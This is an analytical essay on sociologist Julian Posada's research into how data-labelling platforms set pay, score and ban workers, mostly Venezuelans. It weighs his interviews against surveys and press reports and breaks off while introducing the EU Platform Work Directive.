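# Julian Posada on how data-labelling platforms control their workers and the data they produce

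## Who Julian Posada is and what his research rests on

Julian Posada is a sociologist and information scientist who teaches American Studies at Yale University. He studies data work, the human labour that generates, labels or checks data for AI systems, and especially the Venezuelans who do this work from home for online companies that pay by the task. Posada argues that these companies hold nearly unchecked power over pay, scoring and access to accounts. He also argues that this power shapes the data, since workers who can lose their income over a wrong answer will give whatever answer the customer wants. His book *Platform Extractivism* (University of California Press, October 2026) draws together research he began as a doctoral student in 2019.

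### Data work and labelling platforms

Many AI systems learn from examples that people have prepared. Before a car's software can learn to recognise pedestrians, somebody has to mark them in many street images. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) divide data work into four types, a scheme they adapt from the sociologist Paola Tubaro and colleagues.

In some tasks, workers generate data. One client asked workers whether they wore glasses and had them upload a picture of their prescription. Labelling, the most common type of task, means sorting existing data into categories set by the client. For example, a worker reads a short text and marks it as sexually explicit, suggestive or non-sexual. Workers also check the output of algorithms, for example by comparing two lists of search suggestions and picking the better one. The rarest type is impersonation, in which a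 person pretends to be an AI. Miceli and Posada found only one case, from a large social media company. Workers chatted with users as an assistant, took their answers from a set of prepared facts, and had a stock apology ready for questions the facts did not cover.

The client, meaning the firm or research group that orders the data, has two main ways to buy such work from outside. It can go to an outsourcing company, which uses its own employees and managers, or to a labelling platform, which distributes the work online, task by task, to people it treats as independent contractors. The client supplies the task instructions, which tell workers which labels exist and when to use each. The platform offers the tasks to people who have signed up, uses software to judge their answers, pays them, and sends the finished data to the client. Posada (2021), in *Disembeddedness in Machine Learning Data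 Work*, describes these platforms as marketplaces that trade labour as a commodity and deny workers the protections of employment.

Clients and workers hardly meet in this arrangement. Most of the Venezuelan workers did not know whom they were working for, according to *Platform Extractivism* (2026), a Democracy Now! broadcast interview in which Posada said "the algorithm here is the manager". Other companies can also come between client and worker. One platform in his research recruited people for a second platform, which a search-engine company ran for its own use. Some projects on the second platform required special contracts and non-disclosure agreements.

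### From delivery apps to Venezuela

Posada comes from Cali, Colombia, where his father was a factory worker and a member of a cooperative. He moved to France at 18 and trained as a sociologist. In the interview *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026), he recalled that a computer science laboratory of the French national research centre recruited him to study how delivery apps were changing restaurant owners' work. He planned to continue studying the gig economy.

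Posada changed his plans because of the many AI ethics principles that universities, international organisations and companies were issuing around 2018. As a labour scholar, he was upset that they rarely mentioned work. When they did, they treated it as "the future of work", something AI would affect later. But AI already depended on workers, and researchers such as Antonio Casilli (his mentor), Mary L. Gray and Lilly Irani had been studying them for some time. Posada made this point in the title of one of his first publications, *The Future of Work Is Here* (2020).

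Posada chose to study Venezuela after a colleague, Florian Schmidt, gave a talk at a conference in Paris analysing web traffic to data-work sites. Most of the traffic fit the pattern Oxford researchers had found in online freelancing, where much of the work went to countries with strong outsourcing industries, such as India and the Philippines. But Venezuela also sent a lot of traffic, and Schmidt did not know why. Posada told Hendrix that he was then looking for a dissertation topic, spoke Spanish, and knew of almost no research on Latin American data workers. He won funding for fieldwork in the region, but because of the pandemic he had to do all of it online.

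He wrote the dissertation at the University of Toronto, under Alessandro Delfanti. In an early abstract, *The Ghost Workers of Artificial Intelligence*, Posada wrote that AI "does not exist", at least in the sense of machines capable of judgement. Newer systems have made that account of what AI can do outdated, but his argument about who prepares the data never depended on it. Data & Society (2025), a research institute that hosted him for an event, lists visiting posts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, one of Miceli's affiliations. He went to Yale as a postdoctoral associate and stayed as an assistant professor.

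### What "extraction" means

The term "extractivism" comes from Latin American scholarship, where writers such as Eduardo Gudynas and Maristella Svampa criticised governments in the region for living off natural resources in a way that exhausted the land and deepened inequality. Posada follows a 2022 review by Chagnon and colleagues, who use the word for systems that concentrate capital and power by moving wealth from a periphery to a core and draining the periphery of life and resources. He calls a similar process in data work "platform extractivism". Labelling platforms draw value from workers whom economic crisis and older inequalities have made available, and the gains go to technology companies elsewhere.

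Posada speaks of data as a resource but, like other critical scholars of data, considers it a false commodity, an abstraction of reality and not a substance like oil. The platforms' real source of value is the labour that produces the data, together with the support that sustains this labour and that the platforms do not pay for. His 2022 paper, *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work*, describes this support. None of the workers he interviewed lived alone, and mothers, aunts and wives did much of the cooking and cleaning while someone else worked at the computer. Many of the computers were laptops that the Venezuelan government had given to schoolchildren. The state also covered much of the cost of electricity and internet access, while the platforms paid no taxes in the country.

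In *Digital Labor desde Latin America* (Grohmann, Hidalgo Cordero and colleagues, 2025), a panel of conference papers, Posada describes platform recruitment as an "extractivist cycle". A platform starts in a country that has usable infrastructure for online work and is in an economic crisis. It attracts people with easy sign-up, bonuses and sometimes hourly pay, then withdraws these incentives once it has enough workers. Most people leave, and those who remain are often the ones with the fewest alternatives: people in poor health, people who care for relatives and people whose former jobs have gone. Posada sees this pattern in web traffic to 14 platforms. Traffic peaked in the Philippines in 2018 and in Venezuela in 2021, and later rose and fell in Kenya.

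The cycle is the most ambitious part of the thesis, but the support for it is uneven. Posada dates the traffic data to 2017 to 2020, yet the Venezuelan peak and the Kenyan episode came after that, and he does not explain where the later figures come from. He also attributes the platforms' growth to network effects, in which a service such as Facebook becomes harder to leave as more people join. The comparison is loose, because two people who label images on the same platform may simply be competing for the same tasks. The reasons workers gave him for staying are better evidence of dependence than this comparison.

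All of this can be true even if joining did not leave workers worse off. In *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, an excerpt from the opening of the book, Posada (2026) describes a couple, María and Rogelio, who lost their livelihoods in Colombia because of the pandemic, returned to Venezuela and took up labelling with their children. By the summer of 2021 the pay had dwindled and they were looking for other income. They told Posada that they were grateful for what the platforms had given them but that they could not go on. Posada objects to the terms of the exchange, which the platforms can rewrite at will. "They make the rules of the game," he said of the platforms in an article that the Pulitzer Center carried while he was a doctoral candidate.

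### The interviews and the platforms' names

Posada learned most of what he knows about these workers by talking to them. Between February and August 2021, he interviewed 38 people online, in Spanish, about their work, their personal networks and their access to public services. Most were Venezuelans living in Venezuela. In November 2022, he went back to four of them because they understood the market in digital currencies. *Deeply Embedded Wages* (Posada, 2024) gives the number of interviews as 36 in its introduction but 38 in its method section. The book excerpt and the 2022 paper on household support both give 38.

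To protect his interviewees, Posada uses pseudonyms for the three platforms they worked for: Clickrating, Tasksource and Workerhub. The table lists them alongside the Argentine outsourcing company from his joint study with Miceli. "Segmenting" an image means marking out the separate objects in it.

| Name in the papers | Main tasks | Use of the data | Workers in the 2022 joint study |
|---|---|---|---|
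| Clickrating | Data entry; checking algorithmic output | Online search | 6 |
| Tasksource | Classifying and segmenting 2D and 3D images | Self-driving vehicles; internet of things | 8 |
| Workerhub | Classifying images, text and video; segmenting images; transcription | Content moderation; e-commerce | 19 |
| Alamo (outsourcing company) | Collecting and labelling data; content moderation | E-commerce | 10 |

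The last column adds up to 43, two more than the number of workers, because two people worked for both Tasksource and Workerhub.

The book excerpt names real platforms. María and Rogelio's family worked on Hive and Remotasks, and their son, then 13, made the first account, on Hive. But Posada does not say there which of the disguised names, if any, belongs to either company, so a finding about Tasksource or Workerhub cannot count as a finding about a named firm. His general remarks about the industry cannot either. In the conversation with Hendrix, he mentioned Appen and Amazon's Mechanical Turk as examples of the large platforms of the time.

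### Documents, observation and web traffic

The joint study has the widest range of evidence. Miceli and Posada conducted 55 interviews: 41 with workers, six with managers at outsourcing companies in Bulgaria, Iraq, Kenya and India, and eight with client staff, mostly at computer vision companies in Europe. They also collected 210 instruction documents from workers and internet searches, including guides that workers had written for one another. Both researchers coded the texts and compared them with the interviews. The "dispositif" of the title is Michel Foucault's word for a network of texts, practices and objects through which power operates. The study examines these in turn, starting with the wording of instructions, then what people do with them, and then the screens and scores in front of the worker.

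The researchers observed the platforms by signing up and doing tasks themselves. They had much closer access to Alamo, a company in Buenos Aires, where they did fieldwork in person in May and June 2019 and online from August 2020 to February 2021. This included shadowing workers and sitting in on briefings and client meetings, under a non-disclosure agreement that covers, among other things, the clients' identities. Alamo employs around 400 young people from poor neighbourhoods, on a regular wage and under human supervisors. That makes it a useful comparison with the platforms, where software supervises workers. But Alamo is only one company, in another country with a different labour market, so any contrast with the platforms may partly reflect differences between the countries as well as the form of employment.

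*The Coloniality of Data Work in Latin America* (Posada, 2021), a summary of the doctoral project, adds an analysis of web traffic to 93 platforms in the summer of 2020. As with other online labour, demand came mainly from advanced economies and supply from the Global South, but an unusual number of workers were in Venezuela. Posada later ranked Venezuela second only to the United States in traffic to workers' sites. Traffic figures can show where the activity is, but they count visits, and one person may make many. The summary also refers to interviews with workers from four platforms, whereas the later papers cover three.

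### Limits of the sample

Posada could not draw a random sample, because nobody outside the companies has a list of the workers. Even the companies may not know how many there are, because some people run several accounts and some families share one. He asked moderators of eleven open groups on Facebook, Discord, WhatsApp and Reddit for permission to post a call for participants, and then asked his interviewees to introduce him to colleagues. Posada acknowledges that he cannot generalise from such a sample, and the joint study warns of a bias towards people from the same social circles.

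The bias affects some claims more than others. Posada finds that workers rely heavily on online groups for advice and translated instructions, but he recruited the workers through those groups, so he cannot tell how common such support is. Someone who tried a platform for a week and gave up would probably not have seen his call. People with a grievance may have been more willing to answer it, or less willing because they feared losing an account. He could not check for either bias without the platforms' records, which he did not have. Thirty-eight interviews can establish that a practice exists and how workers experience it, but not what share of accounts a platform closes in a month.

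The studies also overlap. A worker whom Posada calls Olivia appears in the joint study and in both of his papers on the interviews, and the 31 platform workers in the joint study seem to come largely from the same pool as the 38. Agreement between the papers is therefore weaker confirmation than if each had its own sample. The joint study includes managers and clients, but it lists nobody from the management of Clickrating, Tasksource or Workerhub. Its account of their software comes from workers, the researchers' own attempts at the tasks, and earlier research on Mechanical Turk.

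Nearly all the fieldwork on the platforms took place between 2020 and 2022, when a pandemic and one of the world's worst inflation rates gave Venezuelans unusually strong reasons to accept poor terms. The main interviews ended more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The people Posada spoke to were mostly labelling roads, household objects and social media posts or rating search results, so their testimony is not direct evidence about the work behind today's chatbots.

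## How platforms set pay and ration work

A worker's income on a labelling platform depends on how much each task pays and how many tasks the worker can get. The platforms Posada studied controlled both. Workerhub users had some choice of tasks, and pay mattered most to them. Clickrating and Tasksource generally assigned tasks, so their workers had to keep watching for them. Posada found that tasks could appear at any hour, including early in the morning, and run out soon after.

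### Getting a task

Some Clickrating tasks were available for only a few seconds. A worker whom Posada calls José said he could catch these only with a bot, a program that sends an alert and a link over Discord or Telegram when a task appears. Small private groups of workers provided the bots. These groups checked members' identity documents and home addresses and charged 3 to 5 US dollars a month, which could be a quarter of an average week's earnings.

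MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) describes similar habits on Appen, another large platform. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan living in Colombia, uses a browser alarm that wakes her when a task arrives at night. She once missed a $100 task while out for a walk, and now she walks only at weekends. Appen offers workers different tasks depending on signals such as their location, speed and proficiency, so Fuentes and her online group share links to tasks. Anyone who clicks a link can claim the task, even if Appen never offered it to them. But each task has a limited number of items, which run out faster when several people work on them.

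Platforms can also shut workers out based on their location. Carolina, who worked for Clickrating, told Miceli and Posada that the platform restricted which jobs were available in Venezuela. According to *Where does AI come from?* (2025), a study of data work in Europe, Africa and Latin America, clients and platforms use perceived poor quality to exclude some workers and pay others less. Some people use VPNs to appear to be in a higher-wage country. Appen told MIT Technology Review that it considers this fraud and closes such accounts.

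Even after finding a task, workers had to pass a qualifying test. On Tasksource they also went through a week-long online "boot camp" and a further evaluation period. The platforms did not pay workers for any of this time. Fairwork, a research project that rates working conditions on platforms, surveyed 752 workers in 94 countries and found that they spent about 26.8% of their time on unpaid activities such as searching for jobs and taking tests, according to the trade news site Outsource Accelerator. With that share of time unpaid, a worker who earns one dollar per paid hour earns about 73 cents per hour worked.

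### Piece rates and the payout threshold

The lowest rate on the three platforms was 30 cents for a thousand tasks, while the best-paid tasks earned a worker a few dollars each. Pay varied with the platform, where the worker lived, how hard the task was and other factors, which the platforms did not always reveal. Classifying an image takes a single click and often pays little, while segmenting one can take around an hour and pays more. Workers liked tasks that involved recording themselves or photographing their families because these paid best, at a few dollars per file. Miceli and Posada write that financial need outweighed any worry about privacy.

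If each task takes two seconds, a worker who is paid the lowest rate and never pauses completes 1,800 tasks an hour and earns 54 cents. Earning 5 dollars takes almost 17,000 tasks, or a little over nine hours. If each task takes four seconds instead, the hourly wage falls to 27 cents and the time needed to earn 5 dollars doubles.

This is close to the figure in Democracy Now!'s summary of its August 2026 interview with Posada, "as little as 50 cents per hour", which refers to the height of the pandemic rather than to 2026. Scale AI, the American company behind the platform Remotasks, gave MIT Technology Review a higher average for Venezuela in 2022, a little more than 90 cents an hour. The magazine's reporter in Venezuela signed up and made 11 cents in two hours, including time spent on a tutorial. A beginner's first two hours don't represent what experienced workers earn, but they show how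 much the hourly figure depends on whether it includes training.

Miceli and Posada put weekly earnings at 15 to 60 dollars, with an average of around 20. A worker would need 40 hours of uninterrupted work to earn 20 dollars at 50 cents an hour, or about 22 hours at Scale's average hourly pay.

Workers could not withdraw this money until they reached a payout threshold of between 5 and 12 dollars. Anyone who fell short had to wait a week. On Appen, where the threshold was 10 dollars, Fuentes made only 6 to 8 dollars in some weeks. Miceli and Posada call the practice "institutionalized wage theft". The term seems too strong for the delay alone, since a worker can still withdraw the money later. It fits better when a platform closes an account before the worker reaches the threshold and keeps the balance.

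### From digital wallet to local currency

Clickrating and Workerhub paid through PayPal. Tasksource used Airtm, a Mexican service with its own digital dollar, AirUSD. Users cannot withdraw AirUSD directly, so workers have to trade it with another user for money in a bank account or another digital wallet. Airtm charged 1.25% for this. In June 2021, PayPal's fee for Venezuelan users started at 0.89%, but Posada reports that it rose with the amount transferred and exceeded 5% on 100 dollars.

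Both services also required proof of identity. Airtm used facial recognition to compare a selfie with an identity card, and Posada reports that it worked poorly for people with darker skin. Roberto, a Black worker on Tasksource, waited a month for approval while moderators threatened to close unverified accounts. Another worker, Andrés, had no passport and received his pay through a cousin's wallet.

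Some Venezuelan shops accepted digital money, but many did not. To buy groceries, workers often had to sell their digital dollars to a local currency trader, who paid bolivars into their bank account. They found traders through the same online groups that supplied bots and relied on the groups' recommendations to avoid fraud. The traders also took a commission, but Posada does not give a typical figure, so his account does not show how much of each dollar workers had left to spend.

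Once workers had bolivars, they had to spend them quickly. Katherine, an interviewee, gave the example of a dollar that cost 2,800 bolivars at nine in the morning and 3,000 by one in the afternoon. Someone who held bolivars over those four hours would lose almost 7% of their dollar value, several times Airtm's fee. Workers who could save therefore kept their money in a digital wallet or bought dollar notes. Eduardo, who worked for Clickrating, put 50 dollars, half a month's earnings, into cryptocurrencies. His investment doubled and then lost value in mid-2021.

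### One family's earnings

María and Rogelio's family, which had returned from Colombia during the pandemic, saw its pay rise and then fall in less than a year. Their son started by labelling street scenes on Hive and made 18 cents. Rogelio, a computer science teacher, joined him and earned just over 2 dollars on his first day. He transferred the money to PayPal to make sure it was real.

The rest of the family then joined in. Posada writes that they learned from YouTube tutorials and that each specialised: the children labelled roads, María supermarket products and Rogelio items in warehouses. They had two computers, and the parents worked what María called "full time". The children took over while their parents rested or cooked lunch.

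The family's best task was "Beast Mode", labelling objects in apartments filmed from ground level. In December 2020, they made 20 dollars in one day, as much as an average worker made in a week, though several people had shared the work. Early in 2021, pay for the remaining tasks dropped sharply. Beast Mode disappeared from Hive, and Remotasks ended a programme that had paid by the hour. By the summer, the family was earning less on Hive than the 5 dollars a week they needed to withdraw their money.

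### Remotasks Plus

Remotasks Plus, Scale's hourly programme, ran in Venezuela from March 2020 to April 2021. Scale offered participants training, a minimum hourly wage and bonuses. After a few months, according to MIT Technology Review, it stopped paying for more than 60 hours a week. Many workers said that the platform undercounted their hours. Scale cut the bonuses at the start of 2021, and when it closed the programme, it told workers that it had been an experiment. Many said they never received their last payment, but Matt Park, a senior vice president at Scale, replied that the company's records showed no outstanding payments.

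In *How do platforms pay data workers?*, Posada, Quijano and Tubaro analysed a dataset from Remotasks that covers the hours, quality, bonuses and payments of every Venezuelan participant. They also interviewed former participants. The number of workers grew throughout 2020, and many made the programme their main source of income. Over time, a few people came to do most of the work while the majority worked limited hours. Participation dropped in 2021, partly because conditions had worsened.

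The study supports the workers' complaints that the criteria for awarding bonuses were unclear. The criteria for imposing sanctions and adding hours were also unclear. The study confirms that Remotasks promised a minimum hourly rate and capped the hours it would pay for, but in their conference abstract the researchers do not state the rate or how often recorded pay fell below it. Posada is the first author, so the study is not an independent check on his work. However, his interviews were mostly with members of worker groups, and the study's data are not limited in that way.

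### Better than the alternatives?

The platforms paid far more than many local jobs, which is the obvious defence of them. Workers told Miceli and Posada that the Venezuelan minimum wage was around 1 dollar a month in March 2021. An average data worker made about 20 dollars a week, more than 80 times as much. Melba, a retired employee of the state oil company, had a pension worth about 1 dollar a month, not enough to buy half a dozen eggs.

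Venezuela's economy offered workers few other options. Oil prices had collapsed in 2014, and political instability and international sanctions made the crisis worse. In 2021, unemployment was 51% and poverty 94.5%, according to a survey of 17,402 households by the Andrés Bello Catholic University. "I've survived because of this platform," Fuentes said of Appen. Working from home had other advantages. Juan, a Tasksource worker, now set his own schedule after working up to 14 hours a day on a farm in Colombia.

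Appen told MIT Technology Review that it adjusts its rates to the minimum wage where each worker lives and takes pride in paying above it. Paying above the minimum guarantees workers little in a country where the minimum wage is a dollar a month, or less than a cent an hour for full-time work. Scale said it was committed to fair wages in every region and regularly reviewed its pay.

The minimum wage is also a poor guide to what people needed. Enrique, a Workerhub user, estimated that his household of four had to earn around 50 dollars a week for food alone. Local work that paid in dollars, such as the car repairs Katherine's husband did, would be a better comparison, but Posada does not make it.

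Posada acknowledges that the platforms gave people access to a stable currency and flexible work, but argues that workers with no alternative cannot refuse when a platform changes the terms. Olivia, a Tasksource worker with diabetes, paid for her own insulin and was afraid to work outside her home during the pandemic, so losing access to the platform would have been life-threatening. On Facebook, some workers proposed a strike because one had apparently succeeded in the Philippines, but it never happened, which Posada attributes to their dependence on the platform. The companies, by contrast, could leave Venezuela for "somewhere else," he told MIT Technology Review.

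A larger comparison by Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, makes it possible to test this argument. They surveyed people in three countries through Microworkers, an international platform, and also used a second platform, Clickworker, for the Spanish-speaking countries.

| | Venezuela | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 214 (2021–22) | 220 (2021–22) | 477 (2023) |
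| Data work is the main source of income | 75% | 31% | 34% |
| Earnings go on necessities | 68% | 20% | 34% |
| More than 20 tasks a month | 51% | 19% | 11% |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | $70 | $83 | $112 |

These results support Posada's account of Venezuela. Three quarters of the Venezuelans relied mainly on data work, even though they earned less from it than respondents in the other countries. The pandemic does not fully explain this, because a follow-up in 2022 suggested that poor economic conditions were still pushing people towards the platforms in Venezuela and Argentina, but not in the rest of Spanish-speaking Latin America.

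But the comparison also suggests that dependence comes mostly from the local economy. Argentina had high inflation too, yet its registered employees earned an average of 614 dollars a month in 2022. Most Argentine respondents used data work to supplement their income, and more than half saved the money. They could afford to stop if the pay fell. Posada's findings about dependence therefore don't automatically apply to everyone who works on these platforms.

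The study also weakens the platforms' defence. Tubaro and colleagues cite an average Venezuelan wage of 138 dollars a month, about twice what their respondents made from data work. The figure comes from a 2023 source, after the worst of the inflation, so it does not refute what workers said about 2021, but it shows how much the pay advantage of data work depends on the year and the local wage used for comparison. The sample is not representative, and Tubaro and Casilli both have close ties to Posada, but the team collected its data separately, on platforms other than the three he studied.

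### Doctors and lawyers

Posada now applies part of his argument to much better-paid occupations. Hendrix, introducing their November 2026 conversation, summarised Posada's view that gig-style terms are spreading "even to doctors and lawyers". The claim is plausible for contracts, since a company can pay a lawyer by the task as easily as it can a student. But Posada's interviews with Venezuelan data workers cannot show how far these terms have spread.

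Qualifications alone offer little protection. Olivia had trained as a petroleum engineer, and 63% of the Venezuelans in the survey by Tubaro and colleagues had a university degree. The Argentine results suggest that another source of income matters more. A doctor with a hospital salary who labels scans in the evening can quit when the rate drops. To show that professionals are becoming dependent as the Venezuelans were, Posada would need to know how much of their income comes from this work, what else they could do, and what their contracts look like.

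### Independent ratings

To improve these terms, Posada mainly proposes that governments or independent researchers evaluate the platforms. He set out the proposal in a chapter of *Decoding Digital Authoritarianism* (2023), a report for Canada's foreign ministry. His model is Fairwork, which began at the University of Oxford and scores platforms on five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Posada hopes published ratings would inform AI companies and other interested parties and start a "race to the top".

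This works only if somebody acts on a bad score. Workers who depend on a platform can hardly leave it, so the pressure would have to come from clients or regulators. Posada notes in the chapter that clients expect cheap data and that governments do not necessarily make platforms follow labour law.

The scores so far have been low. Outsource Accelerator reported that in an earlier round of 15 platforms, the best scored five out of ten and four scored zero. Fairwork's *Scale / Remotasks (Cloudwork)*, a score sheet from before the 2025 ratings, gives the platform one point for working conditions and none for pay or contracts. Fairwork's *Cloudwork Report 2025* covers 16 platforms, including Remotasks and Mechanical Turk, and notes some improvements. Most of the platforms still failed to meet basic standards, according to Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing to meet even the most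 basic labour standards*.

Appen received four out of ten in a separate assessment by Fairwork (2025). The researchers surveyed the workforce and interviewed 14 workers at Appen's centre in Imus, in the Philippines. The score applies to that site, not to the remote platform on which Fuentes waits for tasks.

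## How software scores, watches and removes workers

Software on a labelling platform does much of a supervisor's job by checking answers, timing the work and helping decide who may keep working. Researchers call this algorithmic management. Miceli and Posada describe three checks that they believe Clickrating, Tasksource and Workerhub all used.

### Three ways to check an answer

One check tests consistency by showing a worker the same item again after some time and comparing the two answers. In the researchers' example, a worker sorts photographs of flowers by colour. If the worker gives the same photograph two different colours, the software treats the answer as spam.

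The platforms also used check items, which the client had already labelled, and counted any answer that differed from the client's as an error. The software could also compare workers' answers to the same item and treat the most common one as correct.

The evidence for this last check is weaker because Miceli and Posada did not see the platforms' code. They inferred the check from interviews and from other researchers' observation of Amazon Mechanical Turk. In his paper on household support, Posada mentions only repeated items and check items. The joint study's statement that all three platforms follow "exactly the same three-step process" is therefore more precise than the evidence allows.

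Each check can also fail a good worker. The consistency test fails someone who notices their mistake and corrects it the second time, but passes someone who misreads the instructions the same way twice. Comparison with other workers penalises anyone who is right when most are wrong. Check items depend on the client's own labels, which may contain errors.

### The accuracy score

Tasksource and Workerhub showed workers an accuracy score, the share of their answers that the platform judged correct. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

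accuracy score = matching answers ÷ items checked

Suppose a platform bans workers from a task if they score below 90%, and it has checked ten of one worker's answers. Eight match what the client wanted. In the other two, the worker labelled a stool as a chair, but the client wanted "other furniture". The score is 80%, so the worker loses the task over two answers that many people would accept. If only one answer had been disputed, the score would have been 90% and the worker would have kept the task. Ten more matching answers in a row would raise the score to 90%, but the worker is banned before they can give them.

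The number of items checked matters as well. A careful worker who matches the expected answer 95% of the time, with errors occurring at random, has about a 9% chance of scoring below 90% over ten items, but only about a 1% chance over 100. If scores below 90% lead to a ban, the same worker has nearly a 60% chance of at least one ban over ten tasks with ten items checked in each. All the platform workers in the joint study said that they were often banned from tasks. Some of these bans may have been bad luck, but nobody can tell how many without knowing the platforms' real cut-offs and how many items they checked.

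The score also cannot show whether an answer failed to match because the worker was careless, had a good reason to disagree, or ran into a software bug. Yolima, who worked for Tasksource, said that errors in the tasks occurred "all the time" and that workers warned one another about tasks that marked correct answers as wrong.

MIT Technology Review found similar problems on Remotasks and Appen. Remotasks sometimes crashed while people were working and later penalised them for the incomplete tasks. On Appen, Fuentes received a satellite image of a forest with the labels "tree" and "not trees" but no instructions, and the platform rejected every answer she tried. She also could not complete a test for better-paid content moderation work because the videos she had to judge did not load.

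### What workers see on screen

Workerhub showed the accuracy score in a bar at the top of the screen, next to the number of items completed, the earnings so far and the time spent per task. Tasksource's bar showed the score too. Miceli and Posada compare these displays to features of a game and argue that they reward speed over reflection. Even Clickrating tasks that required a worker's judgement had a timer, although some also had room for comments.

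Workers did not always know what the displays meant. When MIT Technology Review tried Remotasks, a timer ran at the top of the screen with no clear deadline and no obvious way to pause it to go to the bathroom. Scale's Matt Park said that the timer measured inactivity and returned abandoned tasks to the pool. That purpose is sensible, but workers who don't know about it may hurry unnecessarily.

People as well as software watched the workers. Tasksource employees moderated a private Discord channel with about 1,500 members, and workers reposted material on Facebook that moderators had removed. Posada describes the algorithm as the manager, which fits the scoring but leaves out these employees, who answered questions and policed complaints.

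Alamo, the Argentine outsourcing company, measured its workers at least as closely as the platforms did. "We have metrics for everything," said Noah, a team leader. He said the figures showed where workers needed more support. But the company sometimes passed individual scores to clients, and the researchers saw its quality controls as a source of pressure. The main difference was that Alamo's reviewers and team leaders could discuss errors with workers, while on the platforms a low score could lead straight to a ban.

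### Task access and task bans

A worker's record affected which tasks were available to them. Clickrating matched tasks to reputation, which made it hard for newcomers to get started. According to a worker's guide to a Workerhub task on hate speech, only accounts that had already received a payment could open the task. Appen used to divide accounts into four levels, and workers had to perform consistently on the lower two to reach the upper two. When lower-level tasks nearly disappeared, new workers had almost no way to move up. Appen told MIT Technology Review that it had since moved away from the levels but still required specific qualifications for its projects.

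Many task instructions included threats. One document told workers that the client valued their "individual opinion", then warned that anyone giving low-quality answers would lose access and pay. Another covered three-dimensional laser scans, in which faulty data sometimes makes stationary objects appear to move. Workers had to inspect the whole scene before starting, because they would earn nothing for labelling a faulty one, even though the client or platform had supplied the data.

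### Account closures and lost earnings

A worker banned from a task can still look for others on the same platform, but a worker whose account is closed loses access to all of them. Posada writes that the platforms gave no reasons for either and that workers had no recourse against a ban. Workers who lost their accounts also lost any money they had not yet withdrawn, including balances below the payout threshold. Workerhub paid every Tuesday, so a closure on a Monday could cost an average worker about 20 dollars, a week's income.

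Juan, whom Miceli and Posada interviewed about Workerhub, found one day that he could not log in. He said his accuracy had been high and he never learned why he was locked out. He did not ask on the platform's Discord channel because he believed that asking questions there led to a ban. He opened another account with the same email address and worked for a week before the platform closed that one too, without paying him.

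The second closure may have followed from a rule against duplicate accounts, but the first is harder to explain. Juan's story shows that a worker could lose an account and have no safe way to find out why. It doesn't prove that the first closure was unjustified, because nobody outside the company could check his score or look for signs of fraud.

Mario's removal looks more like retaliation. He was in a Tasksource programme that paid by the hour, and he told Posada that the platform had failed to count a night shift of seven or eight hours. He contacted the moderators at around ten in the morning, and one told him to wait for a solution. When he tried to log in at about seven that evening, he found they had removed him from the group.

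The timing does not prove the motive, but MIT Technology Review reported similar cases on Remotasks. Ricardo Huggines, a former computer engineer, said the platform removed him from its hourly programme because he was too vocal about falling pay and rising workloads. Workers in North Africa provided screenshots in which the company threatened to ban anyone who took part in "revolutions and protests". These cases suggest some removals had little to do with data quality.

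Fuentes's suspension from Appen is the best-documented mistake. The company accused her of giving "dishonest answers", then confirmed on appeal that the suspension was an administrative error. Even so, she spent months writing to customer service through Google Translate before she got her account back. Appen said it received thousands of requests a day and was working to respond faster. Unlike the platforms Posada describes, Appen allowed an appeal, but someone who lives on each week's earnings can hardly wait months for an answer.

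### Identity checks and traded accounts

Workers could also lose access to their income if they failed an identity check. Airtm ran the face matching rather than Tasksource, using another company's software. Roberto waited a month for approval and feared he would "practically lose" his job. Posada connects the delay to the software working less well on darker skin, a problem computer scientists have documented in other facial recognition systems. But he gives no error rates for Airtm, and a single delay could have had another cause.

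Some families shared an account, so the account did not reliably show who was working. If four relatives take turns on one account, its accuracy score is an average of their work, and closing it can cut off the whole household's income.

Reputation rules gave established accounts a market value. Eduardo, who worked for Clickrating, described an offer of ten accounts for 100 dollars, with each account priced at about half a week's average earnings. A colleague paid but received nothing, and the group suspected a scam. The group's administrators had the seller's personal details and tracked her down. She had lost electricity and could not transfer the accounts, so she returned the money. On Appen, buying a high-level account was one of the few ways for newcomers to reach better tasks, but the company could close the account for breaking the rules.

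### The platforms' case for checking workers

A platform that pays strangers by the task has good reasons to check their work, because someone could otherwise click at random and collect the money. Traded accounts add to the problem, because the buyer gets a reputation that someone else earned. MIT Technology Review reported that carmakers wanted labels to be at least 99% accurate, because mistakes in the training data for self-driving cars can kill people. Scale said it investigated all complaints and might revoke access for consistently low performance, fraud or spam. Appen said that fraud was increasing and that its support team worked with contributors to clear up misunderstandings.

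This is a strong defence of testing workers. Alamo also used accuracy scores while offering a regular wage and human supervision, so close measurement is evidently compatible with better working conditions. That weakens any objection to the scores themselves. Clients told Miceli and Posada that outsourcing companies delivered better data than platforms, which they attributed to stable teams and direct communication.

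Fraud prevention does not justify how workers were treated after a failed check. A platform could tell a banned worker what kind of error it had found and let a person review the case, while still keeping its check items secret so that workers are not careful only with those. Fraud prevention also does not justify withholding pay for correct answers or removing someone for asking about unpaid hours. These criticisms hold even if most bans were accurate.

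### Data workers in the United States

Data workers in the United States, a much richer country, face some of the same pressures. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. The report is by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and its contractors, and TechEquity, an advocacy group.

Many respondents had an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of these said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. The report also lists complaints about unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work. Workers in Venezuela described similar problems, so a national economic crisis cannot be the only cause.

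The terms of employment differed, however. The US workers had jobs with contractors that supply large technology companies. They earned a median of 15 dollars an hour, about 30 times the 50 cents that Posada cites for the lowest-paid Venezuelans, and 23% had health insurance through their employer. But a quarter relied on public assistance, and 86% worried about meeting their financial obligations. AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that conditions in the two places are similar. Their figures support this for time pressure and insecurity, but not for pay. A union also has an interest in documenting grievances, and a survey of 160 people cannot show how common they are across the industry.

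### The EU Platform Work Directive

European Union law now addresses many of the practices that Posada's interviewees described. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or the Platform Work Directive, covers online tasks as well as delivery and taxi work. Its rules on algorithmic management also protect people who have no employment contract.

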